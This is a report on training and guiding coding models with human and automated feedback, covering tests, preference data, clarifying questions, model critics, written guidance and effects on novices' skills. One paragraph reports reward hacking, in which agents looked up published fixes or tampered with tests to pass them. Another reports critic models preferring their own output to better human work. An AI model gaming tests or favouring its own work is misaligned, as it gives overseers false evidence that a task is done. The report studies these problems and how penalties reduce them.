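Developers mostly use test results through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes test results as relatively easy to obtain and as the most faithful signal for writing code from a description, but also as sparse. If all 30 attempts at a problem fail, the model can't learn from the results which attempt was better. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues chose such problems, and human comments turned 78 of 128 into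 usable examples.

*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on 374 MBPP problems without human comments. The model had up to three attempts at each problem and saw test results between attempts. A second model learned from the results to score programs, and the program with the highest score became the training example. On 500 other MBPP problems, success within three attempts rose from 58.9% to 62.3%, but on HumanEval it fell from 60.4% to 57.9%. These changes can't be compared with the 10 points gained from human comments because the models and numbers of attempts differ too much.

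Preferences can cover qualities that tests miss. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people with work experience in software engineering compared each of 8,857 pairs of answers to coding requests. They said how much better one answer was and gave a short reason. They also considered whether the code followed an established style and had enough explanatory notes. The researchers used these judgements, along with others on general topics, to train reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer and can score any number of new ones.

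If five people each spend five minutes comparing two programs, at the $51 an hour that Chen, Scheurer and colleagues paid, the preference judgement costs about $21. That is almost as much as a comment and corrected program cost together in their study. The judgement also doesn't identify the line that makes one program better.

In a related dataset, *HelpSteer3* (2025), some people write comments on an answer and others edit the answer based on those comments. Developers can then train one model to write comments and another to apply them, so that the models can revise later answers without human help.

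### How far tests and model-written comments have replaced people

Newer methods no longer need a separate repair model. In self-distillation, a model uses feedback on its failed attempt to write a better one, and is then trained to write that version without the feedback. According to *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), this last step matters because a model that only practises revising its work after comments gets better at revising but not at first attempts. A model can write the comments, but *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses error messages and failed tests instead, and finds that the method works better with larger models.

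Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three signals for training a model to reason. Training with step-by-step criticism written by another model led to scores 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than training with only a verdict of right or wrong. The criticism mainly changed the steps where the reasoning had failed. This resembles the 2023 result, in which the model learned more from repairs to its own programs than from the dataset's solutions.

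However, more feedback doesn't always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model learning to write programs for graphics processors succeeded 26.3% of the time after self-distillation with detailed test results and 30.4% without them. The training context included the failed program's outcome but not the program itself, which may have made the outcome hard to interpret.

Models can also create the problems. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent based on a very small model (4 billion parameters). Five rounds of training, each on 300 artificial tasks, raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 39.4% to 61.5%. The developers aimed for tasks at the limit of what the model could learn, which is another way to avoid tasks where every attempt fails. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach on a large scale, using artificial tasks and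 sessions recorded from several coding agents.

Published methods now use tests and model-written feedback for much of the training that teaches models to write correct code. According to Epoch AI, the best laboratories now rely heavily on training environments, which combine a task, the software needed to attempt it and a way to grade the result. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year.

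A model trained on tests can learn to pass them without doing the task. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found agents that looked up the published fix or tampered with the tests. Across three benchmarks, 28.6% of attempts by a model trained without safeguards passed the tests while using a suspected shortcut. When the researchers penalised such behaviour during training, the figure fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

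### Comments from ordinary work

Developers can also train models on comments that people write anyway. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer and replies, "I said YES or NO only." Its method recalculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been if the model had already seen the complaint. Words that become less likely probably caused the complaint, so training makes the model less likely to produce them.

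The Qwen Team applied the same general idea to coding, with 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. A model classified each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral about what the assistant had just done. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. The rest were neutral, since satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next request.

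The researchers compared three ways of training on these sessions. The simplest was to imitate all of the assistant's work equally. Another gave rejected work slightly less weight. The most successful used the reactions to push the model towards approved work and away from rejected work. For each stretch of work S that an engineer had judged, it calculated

r(S) = Σ log(pₙ / pₒ),

where pₙ is the probability that the model in training gives to a token, pₒ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and the sum runs over all tokens in S. Training raised r for approved work and lowered it for rejected work.

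Compared with equal imitation, this method raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal Alibaba benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Discarding the rejected work lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because most of the code in a rejected answer is still sound.

All the engineers were senior, and every version of the model learned from the same sessions. The improvement therefore shows that using people's reactions helps, but not whether senior engineers' reactions are better training data than juniors'. The comments took the engineers no extra work, because they would have written them anyway.

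Many sessions contain no clear reaction. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict, from the record of a session, 24 features of the behaviour in it and any feedback people gave. Developers can use the model's predictions to choose which sessions to train on.

### What laboratories still pay programmers for

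AI labs once hired many programmers to check and improve the code their models wrote. The Information reported that OpenAI had used programmers from the company Turing for this for over a year, and that Google then asked Turing whether the same job would take 500, 800 or 1,000 people.

Programmers are still in demand, but part of their work has shifted from commenting on individual programs to making things a laboratory can reuse, such as good tests, which can each grade thousands of attempts. In a job advertisement titled *Senior Software Engineer*, Surge AI asks experienced engineers to design tasks based on real engineering work, look for weaknesses in models' output, and write tests and success criteria.

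The Qwen Team found faulty tasks, including some whose descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some whose tests expected a spelling mistake. A model could identify many of these faults, but it judged whether the description was clear more reliably than whether the tests matched it.

Models can write grading criteria too, though strong models do it better. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), models wrote criteria for choosing the best of 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem. The chosen attempt was correct 54% of the time with criteria from the best models and 43% to 45% with criteria from weaker ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) studied health questions and found that model-written criteria worked better in training when the model writing them had a reference answer. An expert can therefore supply a good answer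 and let a model write the criteria.

Laboratories also pay people to judge aspects of code quality that tests miss. *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026), a Business Insider report, quotes a contractor who said the project aimed to train Claude Code to write simpler, more maintainable code. In *xAI Human Data*, untilhamza describes similar contract work for xAI, which includes ranking programs by security, maintainability and whether they would be plausible in a real product, and explaining the rankings in writing.

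The job board AITraining.jobs listed 350 open coding roles in AI training on 5 December 2026 (*AI Training Coding Jobs*, 2026). Typical pay was $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60, a little above the $51 an hour that Chen, Scheurer and colleagues paid in 2023.

### Does the annotator's expertise change the trained model?

No published experiment seems to have trained one code model on novices' comments and another on experts' comments, then compared the programs the two models write. Laboratories are willing to pay for experience, which suggests that it matters but doesn't show how much.

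The closest experiment, from 2024, used a model that writes code reviews rather than programs. Lin and colleagues started with CodeReviewer, an older model trained on comments from public projects. Ordinary training weights every comment equally, but they gave more weight to comments from people who had written or reviewed a larger share of the project's earlier changes. The retrained model produced 29% more comments that applied to the code, 129% more that identified faults in what the code did, and 71% fewer confused questions.

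The changes are relative, so they can look large even if few comments improved. The weights reflect experience with a particular project, which is only one kind of expertise. Still, both cases used the same training comments and differed only in how they weighted them, so the improvement must have come from relying more on experienced reviewers.

Developers often don't know how skilled their annotators are. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to estimate each annotator's reliability from the training data alone and give unreliable annotators less influence. The experiments varied expertise directly, but they were simulations and did not involve comments on code.

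*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters at judging between two answers, so only the best human judgements can improve them further. If that also holds for code, cheap novice ratings may be of very little use as training data, however many a laboratory collects.

The same annotators can make better judgements when they have more guidance and better tools. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), giving annotators guidelines and notes on what each request called for as they compared answers improved the resulting reward model by 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and strong language models, the improvement was 3.2 points. The data covered many subjects, so the effect for code alone may differ.

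## Getting good guidance with less expert time

Most people who use a coding agent can't retrain it, but they can change how they use an expert's time. The agent can ask for missing information before it writes code. People can judge proposed tests instead of writing comments, a second model can look for bugs before a reviewer does, and an expert can write advice once for many tasks.

### Questions before coding

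If the accountant asks for a sales report and forgets to mention refunds, the agent can guess or ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking helps. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, then let agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the six models tested, all of which are now well behind the latest models. It solved 89% as many problems this way as it did with the full report from the start. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 54%.

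In that experiment, the agents had to ask. In another, the researchers gave each agent either a full or a shortened report and let it choose whether to ask. The table shows how often each model chose wrongly, even when told that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Asked although the report was complete | Didn't ask although the report was short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% |
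| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0% | 100% |

How often a model interrupts a person matters, as well as how many questions it asks. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed goals, constraints or precise terms from short programming problems. GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the unclear versions and 89.0% of the clarified ones. GPT-5-Coder, a 2025 model, recovered 95% of the missing constraints, taking an average of 1.5 turns per recovered constraint. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, taking an average of 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one, waited for the answer and only then identified the next gap.

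Newer agents still depend heavily on the answers to their questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client without limit, then worked alone. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, completed 67% after asking questions.

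However, agents sometimes misunderstand the answers they get. In a separate test, they had to explain the requirements back, and depending on the model, they got 3% to 6% of the requirements wrong even after the client had fully disclosed them. When an explanation was wrong, the matching part of the program passed its tests 34% to 68% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when the explanation was right. A person could therefore catch some mistakes by asking the agent to explain the refund rule before it starts coding.

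### When to ask

Some missing information becomes apparent only once the work is under way. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five necessary facts in each task and left the agent to decide when to ask. Four models from early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks with full information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to notice the gaps themselves. Their questions covered 24% to 36% of the missing facts. The test is strict, because a program can't pass if even one fact is missing.

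In the benchmark's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. This suggests that an agent should explore before it asks. But it shouldn't wait too long. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that on long tasks, a question about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had done 10% of the work. Questions about inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After that, asking any question gave worse results than never asking.

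The best time for an agent to ask questions is probably after it has read the code and before it changes anything. Claude Sonnet 4 did roughly this in *Ambig-SWE*, exploring first and then asking about four questions per problem. Qwen3 Coder asked about six, many of which it could have answered by reading the code, and obtained a similar amount of information.

Software can also ask questions about a request while the person is still typing it. Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool with simulated authors in *Interactive Prompting Assistant*. Adding the tool before a round of questions on the finished request improved the handling of gaps in the request by 4.5 to 13.0 percentage points over that round alone. The tool helped mainly by reminding authors of things they had left out. Some of the gain may come from having a second chance to ask.

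### What an unnecessary question costs

A two-minute answer from an engineer paid $150 an hour costs $5, whether or not it changes the program. The agent also sits idle until the answer arrives, and its cached text may expire.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding whether to ask. The agent estimates how good its best action would be now, and how good its best action would be after each possible answer. It averages the second estimate over the answers, using the probability of each. It asks only if

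expected result after the answer − expected result now > cost of asking.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it has the refund rule wrong, and a wrong report would cost $50 to fix. Guessing would cost $20 on average, while two minutes of the accountant's time at $35 an hour would cost about $1.17, so the agent should ask. If it were 99% sure, guessing would cost 50 cents on average, so it should go ahead without asking. Asking and guessing cost the same when the chance of error is 2.3%, or 10% if only the engineer, at $150 an hour, knows the answer.

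Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, but not on code. It matched or beat the best carefully tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when the penalty for each question was very large, an agent using the rule could still ask too many. In one game, at the highest penalty, the rule scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The rule depends on the model estimating its own uncertainty accurately, and the *HiL-Bench* results suggest that agents are often confident when they shouldn't be.

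Questions can also fail because the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask only for information that matters and that a user can plausibly know, such as the text of an error message. Given shortened problem reports, an agent solved 22.4% of the problems without questions, 35.6% after GPT-5's questions and 36.8% after CLARITI's. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per problem and CLARITI asked 3.0. If each answer takes two minutes, the user spends about ten minutes per problem with GPT-5 and six with CLARITI.

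When the researchers stopped rewarding answerable questions in training, the success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work. That explanation looks incomplete, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 Nano's questions, 34% of which were also answerable, still raised the success rate to 29.6%.

### Approving tests instead of writing comments

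A person may find it hard to explain what is wrong with a program but easy to recognise a right answer. TiCoder, a system from 2022, is built on this idea. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* describes its procedure in a 2024 study:

1. A model writes several programs for the request, and several tests.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It picks a test that should reveal the most about what the person wants, and asks whether the test is right.
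4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, and repeats if necessary.

Suppose a model has written ten programs to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list, and five of them forget to exclude zero and negatives. All ten return 37 for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7, so asking a person about that list would waste their time. For the list 5, −2, 8, 0, 1, five programs return 14 and five return −1. If the person confirms that 14 is right, the system can discard the five faulty programs without anyone reading the code.

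TiCoder, the system in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), needed an average of 1.7 questions per MBPP problem and 1.5 per HumanEval problem to find a test that matched the user's intent. In a later trial, 15 professional developers judged model-written code. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), they were correct about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and reported less mental effort. The tests that users approve can also show whether a later change breaks something.

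The person can also type the right output instead of approving one. That takes more effort, but the model no longer has to propose the right answer. Either version could work well for the accountant, because she can say that a March sale refunded in April should reduce the March total even if she has never seen the script. Such tests could also save tokens, since concrete examples saved steps in Smékal's experiment.

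The procedure fails when none of the candidate programs is right, since answers can only remove programs. A wrong answer can also discard every correct program, and if a person answers each question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in three questions is about 14%. The published results concern short functions. A few inputs and outputs give little evidence of whether a large application is secure or easy to maintain, and newer systems for checking generated code have the same limit if they rely on examples alone.

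### Model critics that help a reviewer

Finding a fault usually takes a reviewer longer than describing it, so a model that points out likely faults could save much of the time a reviewer spends on each comment. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), using models much weaker than today's. The researchers had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as a reviewer would. They then trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write such comments.

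Human judges preferred CriticGPT's comments to those of paid reviewers in 63% of cases on code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also found more bugs than the reviewers, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they mostly helped by rejecting false reports.

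Checking false reports can use up the time a critic saves. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each report, the time per real bug is two minutes divided by the share of reports that are real. In *ELABORATION*, 23% of the errors reported by a simulated user were real, which would mean almost nine minutes per real bug. For the graduate students, 81% were real, which would mean about two and a half minutes. If most of a critic's reports are false, checking them might take longer than checking the code itself.

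*Beyond Correct Patches* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to explain repairs to beginners with step-by-step advice in simple language, and to experienced developers with short notes giving precise locations and trade-offs. In a study with 200 developers, the beginners preferred the new explanations in 71.5% of comparisons. The model's own repairs also improved, by 5.7 percentage points on introductory problems. But the researchers didn't measure whether beginners found more bugs with its help, and the *MINT* results showed that a preference for a comment can reveal little about its effect on the code.

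A critic's verdict on code from the same model may also be unreliable. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that current models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI drew the tasks from its own research, so the bias may be weaker on code that has tests. Still, a team that lets a critic choose between an engineer's fix and an agent's may end up with the worse one. It is safer to use the critic to find possible faults and leave the choice to a person.

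### Guidance written once for many tasks

An expert who keeps making the same comment can put it in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session. Some of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) already do this, writing down standards and knowledge they used to keep in their heads.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, compared guidance written by people with guidance written by agents. They first examined 1,200 agent runs and found three common kinds of waste: rereading code, writing nearly the same script several times, and repeating a test when nothing had changed. At least one of these occurred in 79% to 98% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, and together they made up 7% to 23% of the cost.

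The researchers then wrote a short set of instructions, known as skills, to prevent this waste. They also had agents write skills from records of earlier runs. On 300 new tasks, the researchers' skills reduced costs by 7.9% to 41.7%, depending on the agent, model and benchmark. The agents' skills reduced costs by at most 22.3%. The researchers wrote general advice, while the agents tended to record details of particular runs that didn't apply elsewhere.

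The largest saving is greater than the share of cost that went to the three kinds of waste in the first set of runs, so the skills probably shortened other work too. The comparison between researcher-written and agent-written skills isn't entirely even, because the researchers drew on their analysis of all the agents, while each set of agent-written skills came from the runs of one agent and model. The skills were about keeping costs down, so the results don't show whether an expert's written advice makes code correct more often.

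Such a file costs little to use. Reading 1,000 tokens of guidance from Claude Fable 5.2's cache 100 times costs two cents. The main expense is writing the file, which comes to $600 if an engineer spends four hours on it at $150 an hour. If the file saves 20% on tasks that use $1 of tokens each, it pays for itself after 3,000 tasks, or after 116 if it also makes one $5 comment per task unnecessary.

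Written guidance covers only the cases its author foresaw, and it can go out of date. An agent that follows last year's refund rule will make the same mistake in every report until someone updates the file. More guidance isn't always better either. Smékal cites a study that found packaged skills may raise token use without improving results.

### Sending only some cases to an expert

The formula for cost per solved problem compares novices and experts on average, but a company can also decide case by case. It should send a case to the expert when

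(expert's chance of success − novice's chance of success) × cost of a wrong result > extra cost of the expert.

In an invented example, a wrong result costs $200 to fix, a novice's comment costs $1 and an expert's costs $30. For a wrong label on a chart, the novice might succeed 95% of the time and the expert 99%. Using the expert would save an average of $8 in fixes, which doesn't justify the extra $29. For the refund rule, the chances might be 50% and 95%. The expert would then save an average of $90, which is more than the extra $29, so the expert should handle that case.

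The company has to estimate these chances before anyone has solved the problem, so it needs a warning sign that appears early. There are several candidates:

- **The part of the program that changes.** A company can send every change to payroll or login code to an expert, without asking a model's opinion.
- **Disagreement between programs.** If several attempts at the same request behave differently, as in TiCoder, the request probably leaves something open.
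- **The agent's own rating.** In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent rates from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves unsaid, and has to ask if the rating reaches a set threshold.

Claude Sonnet 4's error rates in *Ambig-SWE* give a rough idea of how well such a sign could work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases need an expert, and the agent misses 18% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The expert then comments on 109 cases, 82 that need an expert and 27 that don't, and novices handle the other 891. This saves about $25,800 compared with paying for expert comments on all 1,000, but 18 cases that need an expert don't get one. If each of those 18 leads to an error that an expert would have prevented, the rule saves money only if the errors cost less than about $1,400 each, and an error in payroll or security code could easily cost more.

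Real requests would probably be harder to sort, because the researchers had removed a lot of detail from the shortened reports. An incomplete request doesn't always need an expert, since the person who wrote it may be able to fill the gap. Agents that are confident and wrong are the most dangerous, because they don't flag their mistakes. A company could have an expert check a small random sample of the unflagged cases to estimate how often this happens.

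No published study seems to test a rule for dividing feedback on code between novices and experts. The nearest evidence is about which questions an agent should ask at all. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that collects many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, the method balanced missed and needless questions better than three other methods on all four agents tested. Chen and Stratton found that companies already route reviews by hand, mostly to people who know the code.

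### Can novices take over the expert's job?

How to help a novice give good guidance depends on whether they lack programming skill or domain knowledge. Questions and proposed tests draw on domain knowledge, so they may let an accountant who can't program give guidance without a programmer to put it into technical terms. They don't help an intern who doesn't know the refund rule. Written guidance can give the intern the rule, but an expert still has to write it and keep it current.

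A critic supplies programming knowledge, but someone has to notice when it is wrong. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which beginning computer science students understood model-written code and its explanation in only 32.5% of tasks. A critic probably can't replace the expert for such beginners, but it may save the expert time by handling the easy faults first.

Heavy use of AI may also keep novices from becoming experts. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, Anthropic, January 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They wrote two small features with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the features about two minutes faster, a difference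 small enough to be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. According to Anthropic, the people who worked by hand ran into more errors and may have learned from resolving them. The scores also varied with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
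| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people who sought explanations averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. But they chose to work that way, and may have been more curious or skilled to begin with. The groups were also very small, and because the quiz came right after the task, the trial didn't measure what people would remember months later.

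Two other studies suggest the same thing, though neither proves that AI was the cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming-contest website. A practice pattern linked to AI use was associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those connected to elite competitions.

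A company that has novices give more of the feedback with AI help may therefore save expert time now but have fewer capable reviewers later. Asking novices to write their own diagnosis before they see the critic's might prevent some of this, and it doesn't have to take long. In Anthropic's trial, the seven people who asked the AI only about concepts fixed their own errors and still finished in about 22 minutes, slightly faster than the average for either group.
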